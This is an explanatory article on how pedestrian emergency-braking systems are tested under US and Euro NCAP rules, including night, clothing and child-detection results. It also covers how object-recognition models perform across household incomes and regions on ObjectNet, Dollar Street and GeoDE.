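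| Adult standing with its back to the car | A quarter of the way across | 10–55 km/h | Daylight; dark with low beams; dark with high beams |
| Adult walking away from the car at 5 km/h | A quarter of the way across | 10–65 km/h | Daylight; dark with low beams; dark with high beams |

The car must warn the driver and then brake without touching the mannequin. A car that slows from 60 km/h to 5 km/h before contact still fails. The tester may pick any speed in the range, and the rule allows no failed runs.

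This is a demanding test of timing. In the child's scenario, the sides of the parked cars can be as little as 2.2 metres from the middle of the test car's path. At 5 km/h, the child covers that distance in about 1.6 seconds, during which a car doing 50 km/h travels 22 metres. If the brakes can slow the car at 0.9 g, or 8.8 m/s², the stopping distance is

v² / 2a = 13.9² / (2 × 8.8) ≈ 11 metres

so the system has 11 metres, or about 0.8 seconds, to recognise the child and bring the brakes to full force.

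The range of people and conditions is much narrower. The tests use one adult mannequin and one child mannequin, neither in a wheelchair. The child mannequin appears in one of the twelve combinations of scenario and light, and never in the dark. Daylight means at least 2,000 lux on the road and darkness at most 0.2 lux, which leaves out dusk and most lit streets. Kidd and Spivey note that federal guidance recommends 20 lux at pedestrian crossings, so the tests also leave out well-lit crossings at night. The road must be dry, without rain or fog, and the car may not drive towards a low sun. Apart from the parked cars in the child's scenario, nothing may stand within 7.4 metres of either side of the car's path.

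The night tests are there partly because of earlier research. IIHS's president, David Harkey, told Carrier Management (2024) that the institute had asked NHTSA for them after finding that existing systems performed poorly in the dark.

A system that brakes at the slightest sign of an obstacle could pass all of these tests, so the rule also includes two tests for false alarms. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, and in the other, it drives between two parked cars. It must not brake hard on its own in either test. Neither includes a person, so the rule doesn't test whether the car brakes needlessly for someone waiting on the pavement, which would be a common sight in a city.

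### The compliance date

As of early December 2026, most manufacturers still have to comply with the automatic emergency braking mandate by 1 September 2029, and small ones a year later. On 24 November, NHTSA proposed delaying both deadlines by two years, to 2031 and 2032. The public has 60 days from the proposal's official publication to comment, so the extension is not yet final, although the headline of NHTSA's press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests it is.

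NHTSA says it wants the delay because the technology has not advanced as fast as it expected. In its preliminary tests, cars from the 2025 model year had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency also wants data on unnecessary braking. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the move "an unnecessary delay" and found it odd that the same department was speeding up the approval of self-driving cars, which also rely on automatic braking.

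*The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes how litigation and a regulatory freeze had already left manufacturers unsure when the rule would take effect and in what form. If the failures at night are real, they are a reason for testing in the dark whenever the rule takes effect, because the same cars would have passed under a daylight-only rule.

### What Euro NCAP adds

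Euro NCAP rates new cars for European buyers. A manufacturer can sell a car with a poor rating, so Euro NCAP can ask for more than the legal minimum. Its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) sets out the current tests, which have applied since January 2026.

The new approach relies on "robustness layers", which are variations on the standard scenarios. The manufacturer claims a level of performance across these variations, and a laboratory checks the claim under the conditions in Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026). For frontal collisions, these include changes to the speed, the starting position, the clutter around the road, obstructions and glare. In one condition, the adult pedestrian crosses as in the standard scenario but at 8 km/h. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Low Speed Collisions Protocol* (2026) also combines performance predictions with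 verification tests.

The US rule excludes clutter and glare from its tests. This makes results easier to repeat and failures easier to attribute to the car, but including them would better show how the car will behave on a street with bins, signs and a setting sun. The frontal verification conditions have no separate heading for clothing.

When it announced its 2026 changes, Euro NCAP also promised frontal crash tests that consider a wider range of drivers and passengers, including older people and children.

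### The reflective jacket

In IIHS's usual tests, the adult and child mannequins both wear a black shirt and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey, who work at the institute, studied whether clothes that make pedestrians easier for drivers to see also help automatic braking. The clothes were ordinary safety products, unlike the shirts and patches that researchers design to defeat detectors.

The tests used three small SUVs from 2023, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. All three had forward-facing cameras and two also had radar. Each car approached a crossing at 40 km/h (25 mph) in the dark while an adult mannequin walked across from the near side or the far side. The mannequin wore one of four outfits: black clothes, black clothes under a reflective running jacket, black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, or white clothes. Strips in these places help drivers recognise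 the movement of a walking person.

Three levels of street lighting brought the total to 24 conditions on low beams. Two more conditions used high beams and black clothes without street lighting. The researchers ran each condition up to three times and stopped early if the outcome was clear.

The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of 167 runs. The Honda hit it in 84% of its 55 runs, the Mazda in 88% of 59, and the Subaru in one of 53. These rates depend on the researchers' mix of outfits and lighting, so they aren't estimates of how often the cars would hit people on the road.

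IIHS gives the average reduction in speed, where 0% means that the car hit the mannequin at full speed every time and 100% means that it always stopped. Neither the paper nor IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) breaks the collisions down by outfit.

| Car | Street lighting | Black, low beams | Jacket, low beams | Strips, low beams | White, low beams | Black, high beams |
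|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Honda | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% | Not tested |
| Honda | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% | Not tested |
| Mazda | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% | 68% |
| Mazda | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% | Not tested |
| Mazda | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% | Not tested |
| Subaru | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% | Not tested |
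| Subaru | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not tested |

The strips had the clearest effect. The Mazda slowed for the mannequin in black under every kind of lighting, but never when the same black clothes had strips on them. For the Honda, the comparison is only informative with street lighting, because on an unlit road with low beams it didn't slow for any outfit.

Each figure comes from at most six runs, so small differences mean little. The Honda's drop from 95% to 62% for white clothes as the light increased may be chance. The Subaru's 82% is also an average. IIHS writes that the car slowed by more than 80% even in the run that ended in a collision, but this doesn't fit its other figures. Two runs in each of 26 conditions make 52, so the 53rd was probably an extra run in the condition where the car failed. That would make five runs with strips at 10 lux. If four were perfect and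 the average was 82%, the car slowed by only about 10% in the fifth. A single run at 10% would also fit the Subaru's overall average of 98%, while a single run at 82% would not.

In an earlier night-time test by IIHS, the Forester earned the top rating, "superior", and the CR-V earned "advanced"; IIHS had not rated the CX-5 at night. That test could not have revealed a problem with reflective clothing, because its mannequins never wore any. IIHS doesn't explain why the CR-V, using its low beams, failed to slow at all for a mannequin in plain black.

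The effect of street lighting also depended on what the mannequin wore. When it wore black, both the Honda and the Mazda did much better at 20 lux than without lighting. With a reflective jacket, the lighting made no difference to the Honda's performance, and with white clothes, the Mazda did slightly worse under the lighting. If the mannequin had worn only black, a city might have expected brighter crossings to help everyone.

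Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have registered the strips as separate pieces instead of a whole person, though they did not test this. They also point out that road workers wear strips on bright orange or yellow material, not on black, so the result may not apply to road workers' clothing. The American Automobile Association (AAA) has since tested clothing that roadside assistance crews wear. The clothing's effect at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, so workers can't assume that it helps with every car.

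### Children, skin tone and street photographs

Two mannequins can't show whether braking systems work equally well for different groups of people. Researchers have looked for such differences by testing detectors on photographs taken from cars. In 2019, Wilson and colleagues studied skin tone using one image set and two general-purpose detectors. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images from Europe and the United States. Four were general-purpose detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, and four were designed to detect pedestrians.

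Two annotators labelled pedestrians as male or female and as adult or child. The American images already had skin-tone labels. The researchers didn't label skin tone in the European images because too few dark-skinned people appeared in them. The table gives the share of pedestrians missed, averaged over the eight detectors.

| Group | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
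| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Light-skinned | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Dark-skinned | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults. The paper describes the miss rate for children as "20.14% higher", meaning 20.14 percentage points. In relative terms, the detectors missed children 85% more often. This gap barely affects the overall miss rate of about 24.3%, because only 591 of the 20,115 pedestrians with age labels (2.9%) were children.

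Miss rates were higher at night than by day, by 22 percentage points for children and 19 for adults. The proportional increase was larger for adults, whose rate doubled, while the children's rose by about half. The miss rate was highest for children in the dark, a combination the US rule leaves out. Few children are out at night (fewer than 2% of the pedestrians with age labels in the European night images), which may justify giving this combination less weight in an average, but not leaving it out of the tests.

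The average difference in miss rate by skin tone was under half a percentage point and not statistically significant. But three of the four general detectors missed *light-skinned* people significantly more often, by 2 to 4 percentage points. At night, the four general detectors missed an average of 9.2% of light-skinned people and 3.8% of dark-skinned people. The size of that gap is very uncertain, because the published rates imply that the night images included only 119 dark-skinned pedestrians, of whom each detector missed between three and six. The pedestrian-specific detectors add little to the comparison because they missed between 73% and 93% of both groups at night, too many to reveal a difference between the groups.

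### Labels, places and distance

Annotators judged people's age and gender from the images alone. They agreed closely with each other, but they could still make the same mistake, such as labelling a short adult as a child. They labelled only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed, and often couldn't judge gender even for them. In the European night images, 4,233 people have an age label and 2,583 have a gender label. At night, the detectors missed 37.7% of adults overall but a smaller share of both the men and the women with gender labels, which suggests that people without a gender label were also harder to detect. A study that needs labels therefore tends to exclude the people the detectors are most likely to miss.

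The cameras also recorded the groups in different places and at different times. The eight detectors missed women more often than men mainly at night, and seven of them showed a significant gap in the European night images. The women in those images might have worn darker coats than the men, walked in different streets or stood farther away. Comparing day with night has a similar weakness, since many of the night images come from a set with no counterpart among the American daytime images. Li and colleagues propose brightening images to make detection fairer, but their evidence doesn't separate the effect of brightness from that of everything else that changes after dark.

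The average age gap was almost the same in rain (21.6 points) as without it (21.3). Three of the pedestrian-specific detectors no longer had a significant age gap in rain, and the paper suggests that rain may reduce bias. But the rates imply that the rainy pictures included only 20 children, too few for many real gaps to reach significance.

Size is the most likely reason why the detectors miss children. For a person of height H at distance d, the height in the image is roughly

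h = f × H / d

where f is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. With an f of 2,000, an adult of 1.75 metres is 50 pixels tall at 70 metres, and a child of 1.15 metres is 50 pixels tall at 46 metres. Li and colleagues show that children and missed pedestrians both tend to have small boxes. They don't compare children with adults of the same size in the image, which would show whether anything besides size matters. If size explains the whole gap, a sharper camera might close it; otherwise developers may need more pictures of children for training.

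Distance also determines how dangerous a miss is. At 22 metres, where the child in the US test can come into view, a 1.15-metre child would be about 105 pixels tall, more than twice the study's minimum. The paper's single miss rate combines all sizes, so it doesn't show how often a detector would miss a child when the car has to brake.

### From research detectors to cars on sale

A car's braking system has its own camera and training data, receives many frames a second and may use radar, so missing a child in one picture doesn't mean the car will hit the child. But radar doesn't remove the problem, since at least one of the two SUVs that did badly in the clothing experiment had it.

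Tests of production cars show rapid improvement but remaining weaknesses in the dark. In AAA's tests, the share of night-time collisions avoided rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025. Teledyne FLIR's *FMVSS No. 127 Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Test Report* found that several 2024 cars passed every daytime pedestrian test in the US rule but not every night test. The only system to pass them all used a thermal camera. Teledyne FLIR makes thermal cameras, so it had an interest in that outcome, but NHTSA's preliminary results for 2025 cars also show trouble in low light.

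The thermal test needed a heated mannequin to imitate body heat. A mannequin has to resemble a person in whatever way the car's sensor measures, and one that looks realistic on camera may be a poor substitute for a person when the car uses another kind of sensor.

These tests used real cars and mannequins, while Li and colleagues tested research software on images of real people. Neither method can establish whether a car on sale brakes later for a dark-skinned pedestrian or a small child at night. Testers could get better evidence by using mannequins of several sizes and skin tones in varied clothes, or manufacturers could run their own detectors on labelled street images and publish the results.

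### Tuning to a published test

Manufacturers know how the test mannequin looks and moves, and a good rating helps sell cars. Kidd and Spivey warn that standard mannequin requirements may encourage manufacturers to design their systems too narrowly. They say the detection software may be "too brittle to cope with variations in the appearance of pedestrians".

Even without cheating, engineers who spend their time on the cases in the test will have less time for other cases. Some of the effect is welcome. IIHS reports that manufacturers have been working on night-time performance in response to ratings that now emphasise it.

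The clothing experiment is consistent with tuning but doesn't prove it. Reflective strips might dazzle a camera or break up the outline of a body even if the system's makers had never seen the standard mannequin. If a system detected the mannequin clearly better than real people of the same size, in the same clothes and light, that would be evidence of tuning. Testers could check this with recorded images, without putting anyone in front of a moving car.

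Manufacturers gain less from tuning a system to specific tests if the test conditions vary. If a system fails in 10% of realistic conditions, a laboratory that tests ten conditions chosen at random has a 65% chance of finding at least one failure, and it needs 29 for a 95% chance. With a fixed, published list, the chance could be zero, because the manufacturer can fix only the listed cases.

Keeping the test conditions secret has drawbacks. A company can't show that it complies with a law if it doesn't know how its cars will be tested, and manufacturers object when procedures are missing. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025) reports that NHTSA postponed new ratings, including one for pedestrian braking, by a year after an industry group complained that the agency hadn't published its pedestrian test procedures. Choosing conditions at random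 also makes cars harder to compare, because one car may get easier conditions than another.

Regulators could avoid most of this by publishing the range of test conditions but not the ones drawn from it. The US rule already does this for speed. Manufacturers know that the test speed will be between 10 and 60 km/h, but not what it will be. Regulators could treat clothing, mannequin size and street lighting the same way, using one draw for every car tested in a given year. The main obstacle is cost, since four outfits would turn the rule's 12 combinations into 48, before any repeat runs or changes of speed. Euro NCAP's method of checking manufacturers' claims is cheaper because the laboratory needs to run only some of the tests, but Euro NCAP publishes the variations, so engineers still know which differences to prepare for.

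## Household objects photographed in other homes and countries

Testing vision systems on household objects avoids many of the difficulties of testing them on people. A tester can photograph a mug upside down on a bathroom floor, or compare how well a system recognizes soap in Nepal and in Britain, without labeling anyone's skin tone or putting anyone at risk from a car.

Object recognition software names the object in a picture. Researchers have long measured its accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of web photographs first released in 2010, usually using 1,000 object classes. Photographs shared online tend to show objects the usual way up and in their usual place, so software can score well partly by learning what surrounds an object. It can then do worse when the surroundings change.

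### ObjectNet

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph objects in their own homes, to break the link between object and setting. An app randomly assigned each photograph one of four rooms, one of three viewpoints and one of 50 rotations. It showed workers an animated box turning into the required position, but almost never a picture of the object, because a picture might have influenced which example they chose.

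The researchers collected 95,824 photographs for ObjectNet from 5,982 workers and kept 50,000, in 313 classes. In many of the rejected pictures, workers who didn't own the object had photographed an image of it on a screen. ImageNet has 113 of the same classes, so researchers could test existing models on those classes without retraining. Six models from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet's pictures of the same classes. In a preliminary test, people were right about 95% of the time.

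Barbu and colleagues also examined one model that was right 29% of the time. Between the best and worst settings of each factor, its accuracy differed by about 15 percentage points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for viewpoints. They concluded that these three factors account for much of the fall in accuracy.

The gaps are probably overstated, because the researchers ranked the settings separately for each class before averaging. Each class has about 160 photographs, or 40 per room. In a class with 29% accuracy, the best room would score about 15 points above the worst by chance, even if the model were equally accurate in every room. For the three viewpoints, chance would produce a gap of about 10 points.

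### Cropping and labels

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, argued that part of the fall in accuracy on ObjectNet came from how its pictures are labeled rather than from rotation or background. ImageNet pictures usually show a single object, but many ObjectNet pictures show several and have only one label, so a model that names the table instead of the banana lying on it is marked wrong.

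Borji drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 ObjectNet pictures from classes shared with ImageNet, then ran models on the contents of the boxes. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than Barbu and colleagues had reported for whole pictures, and 20 to 30 points higher than in Borji's own tests on whole pictures. One model recognised 27% of bananas in whole pictures and 70% in cropped ones. Even after cropping, accuracy was still much lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

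Cropping by hand also helped the classifiers in the early road-sign tests. Tests on cropped pictures measure only how well a model recognises an object, but a phone app would have to find the object first. Accuracy on whole pictures is therefore closer to what a user would experience, provided the label names the object the user wants identified.

Later models have closed the gap. Many of them are vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text and can name an object by choosing the label that best fits the picture. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports these results:

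| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, large version | 75.5% | 69.9% |
| SigLIP, large version | 80.5% | 77.9% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | 85.0% | 88.0% |

ImageNet includes many classes that are hard to tell apart, such as five kinds of turtle, while ObjectNet's makers avoided classes that were too similar. The higher score on ObjectNet therefore doesn't mean that unusual rotations have become easier than ordinary ones. Still, the rise from 29% to 88% is far larger than cropping or labelling could explain.

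### Dollar Street

ObjectNet's makers specified the rooms and camera angles but let workers choose the individual objects, such as which mug to photograph. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested whether software recognises the things that people in different countries own. It used Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of homes made to show how people live at different incomes. According to *Predicting Economic Welfare with Images on Wealth* (2022), the photographers interviewed each household, aiming to measure its consumption rather than its income, because savings and loans make consumption a steadier guide to living standards.

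DeVries and colleagues used 20,455 pictures in 117 classes from a collection covering 264 homes in 54 countries, leaving out abstract classes such as "most loved item". They tested cloud services from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, and one freely available model. A result counted as correct if a human judge thought any of the system's first five guesses matched the label.

Average accuracy was about 10 points lower in homes living on less than $50 a month than in homes above $3,500, with incomes adjusted for local prices. All six systems were less accurate in poorer homes. Average accuracy was also about 15 points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. Given a picture of soap from a home in Nepal, all five cloud services suggested food.

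Because richer homes are concentrated in certain countries, the researchers repeated the comparison on 2,221 pictures from India alone. Accuracy still rose with income, which suggests that differences between countries don't fully explain the gap. But the Indian pictures come from few homes, about 29 if they match the overall average of 77 pictures per home. Each income band, with about 200 pictures, would then represent only about three homes. The comparison between countries also relies on few homes, an average of five per country.

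### Why accuracy falls with income

DeVries and colleagues suggest several causes:

- The objects themselves differ. Soap may be a bar in one home and a bottle with a pump in another.
- The settings differ. A home without a bathroom keeps its toothbrushes somewhere else.
- Training pictures come mostly from richer countries, partly because their collectors searched the web in English. A search for "wedding" in Hindi returns different pictures from the same search in English.
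- Some labels describe what an object is for. In poorer homes, a picture labelled "refrigerator" may show pots used to keep things cool.

The last of these is a problem with the test. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) gives the example of a straw mat labelled "bed". A model that answers "mat" has recognised the object but is marked wrong under that label. The paper adds two descriptions to such pictures, one for the function ("object used for sleeping") and one for the object itself ("straw mat").

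Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023), in *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, tried to separate the causes. Annotators compared about 14,000 Dollar Street pictures with three typical pictures of the same class and marked the differences from a list of 16, including pose, background and texture. For each factor X, the researchers then calculated

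error ratio = (P(X | error) − P(X)) / P(X)

which is zero if the factor is as common among a model's mistakes as among all pictures, and 1 if it is twice as common. Texture, darker lighting and objects partly hidden from view were the factors most closely associated with mistakes in low-income homes. Annotators marked texture in 10.2% of pictures from low-income homes and 2.0% from high-income ones.

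A model trained to rely less on texture had 4.1 points higher accuracy on low-income pictures marked for texture. Only about a tenth of low-income pictures had that mark, so the gain for the whole low-income group is about 0.4 points. By comparison, CLIP's accuracy fell by 25.7 points from high to low incomes. Texture may be a cause of this gap, but training a model this way would barely reduce it.

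The three typical pictures were the ones an older model had classified correctly with the most confidence. The annotators were therefore partly describing how each picture differed from pictures that were already easy for software to classify, so it isn't surprising that some of those differences were common in misclassified pictures.

Image resolution had almost no correlation with accuracy. Labels are harder to rule out as a cause of the accuracy gap. The first annotators disputed 18.1% of them, so Gustafson and colleagues showed the disputed pictures to people from six countries. People from the region where a picture was taken rejected its label 49% of the time, and people from elsewhere rejected it 47% of the time. The researchers concluded that regional differences in the meaning of words matter little. But labels that seem odd to people everywhere could widen the gap if they are more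 common in pictures from poor homes.

### GeoDE, photographs made to order

Dollar Street photographers left lighting and clutter as they found them. To get a more uniform set, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid more than 4,500 people to photograph objects in six regions of the world. The resulting dataset, *GeoDE*, has 61,940 pictures in 40 classes, with roughly equal numbers for each combination of class and region. The pictures cost $1.08 each, about $67,000 in total, not counting the researchers' time.

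The makers asked workers to photograph one object in good light, with nothing in front of it, filling at least a quarter of the picture. They chose classes that they expected to look different around the world. They had to explain what they meant by "stove" because workers initially submitted too few pictures of stoves.

CLIP's accuracy ranged from 78.7% in Africa to 85.8% in Europe. The gaps were much larger for some objects. It recognised 95% of stoves in the Americas but 67% in East Asia, and over 88% of fences in Europe but 60% in Africa.

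*DataComp* (2023) found that the same models had a smaller gap between their best and worst groups on GeoDE than on Dollar Street. GeoDE's instructions probably explain part of the difference, because they exclude dark pictures and hidden objects, two of the three factors that Gustafson and colleagues had linked to mistakes. The households probably differ too, since GeoDE's workers needed a phone with a camera and an app, while Dollar Street includes homes without internet access. A company that tested only on GeoDE could conclude that its software works nearly equally well everywhere without having tested it on photos from the poorest homes.

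### Higher averages, persistent gaps

Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, compared 98 models, from older ones to large vision-language models. For every extra point on ImageNet, the models gained about 1.5 points on ObjectNet but only 0.5 on Dollar Street. Accuracy on Dollar Street improved almost twice as fast for pictures from Europe as for those from Africa, and the gap between the two more than tripled from the least accurate models to the best. A rising average was therefore no evidence of more equal performance, although some widening is expected because a model that recognises almost nothing can't have a large gap.

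In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether much more training data would help (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*). They trained models on 1, 10 and 100 billion pictures with text in many languages, using the same amount of computation each time. The table gives the accuracy of their largest model on Dollar Street, by monthly household income.

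| Training pictures | Up to $200 | $200–685 | $685–1,998 | Over $1,998 | Gap between top and bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 32.3% | 44.9% | 58.4% | 64.5% | 32.2 points |
| 10 billion | 33.9% | 46.3% | 58.6% | 66.9% | 33.0 points |
| 100 billion | 34.1% | 48.2% | 62.2% | 66.1% | 32.1 points |

Training the largest model on a hundred times as much data raised its accuracy in every income band but left the gap between bands unchanged. Wang and colleagues write that the largest dataset reduces disparity, but on Dollar Street it did so mainly for their smallest model, whose gap fell from 32.5 to 29.0 points. The middle-sized model's gap grew slightly. The largest model's average accuracy, about 53%, gives each income band equal weight, so its accuracy in an app used only in the richest homes could be 66%.

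These gaps can't be compared directly with the 10-point gap in the 2019 study, because a person in that study could accept any reasonable description among five guesses, while Wang and colleagues matched Dollar Street's topics to a fixed list of ImageNet classes.

On GeoDE, the largest model's accuracy rose from 91.5% to 93.6% in Africa and from 95.2% to 96.3% in Europe. This narrowed the widest regional gap from 3.6 to 2.7 points. But the error rate fell by about a quarter in both regions, so the model still made about 1.7 times as many mistakes on pictures from Africa as on pictures from Europe.

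*SigLIP 2* reports a similar result for a newer training method. Average accuracy on Dollar Street rose from 52.1% to 55.2% between two models of the same size, but the researchers found very little or no benefit when they compared results by income or region. Both projects trained on several languages, so adding languages to the training data doesn't seem enough to remove the gap. The largest model that Wang and colleagues tested had about 600 million parameters, and the much larger models released since might do better.

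The source of the training pictures remains a plausible cause. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) used captions from three widely used training sets to estimate where pictures of 20 common things, such as houses and roads, came from. It found that some regions were represented much better than others. More data from the same sources may just add more pictures of the same kinds of homes.

Richards and colleagues had more success with a small amount of relevant data. They retrained only the last layer of a model, which turns visual features into a label, on Dollar Street pictures. This reduced the regional gap from 17.1 to 5.5 points on Dollar Street and from 4.9 to 1.6 on GeoDE. The earlier layers hadn't changed, so the model must already have been detecting useful features but giving them the wrong labels.

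### Assigned conditions and everyday conditions

ObjectNet's app assigned objects to rooms at random, which makes it possible to identify causes of poor performance. If software does worse in bathrooms than in kitchens, the reason can't be that people keep different objects there. The simulated tests of road signs applied the same principle to weather and angle. However, discarding nearly half of ObjectNet's photographs could have upset the balance of objects across rooms if some instructions were harder to follow than others.

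ObjectNet varied the room, viewpoint and rotation all at once, though changing one condition at a time would have made the comparison even simpler. Researchers can use the set to estimate the average effect of each condition, but can learn little about combinations. Four rooms, three viewpoints and 50 rotations make 600 combinations, and each class has only about 160 pictures. That is too few to tell, for example, whether a chair on its side is harder to recognise in a bathroom.

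Random assignment also makes overall test accuracy a poor predictor of everyday performance, because the test includes views that people rarely photograph, such as upside-down chairs. Richards and colleagues argue for testing on naturally occurring differences rather than ones researchers chose in advance. This lets a test include things nobody thought to vary, such as an unfamiliar kind of stove. But income, lighting, objects and labels then vary together, so annotating the pictures afterwards can reveal associations without establishing causes.

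Natural pictures may not represent how people use a product. Dollar Street's photographers chose the homes and took the pictures. DeVries and colleagues mention that object recognition can be used in aids for people with impaired vision, and someone who can't see the screen will frame a picture differently from a professional. To estimate how often such an aid will fail, a tester needs pictures taken by the people who use it.

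Barbu and colleagues call for both kinds of dataset, and one study could combine them. Participants in many countries could photograph each object where they normally keep it, then again on a plain surface in good light. Suppose a model recognises 80% of objects from rich homes and 50% from poor homes in the first set, and 85% and 65% in the second. The gap falls from 30 points to 20, so the settings account for about 10 points, and the objects and their labels for the rest. At GeoDE's price, a second photograph of every object would have cost about $67,000 more.
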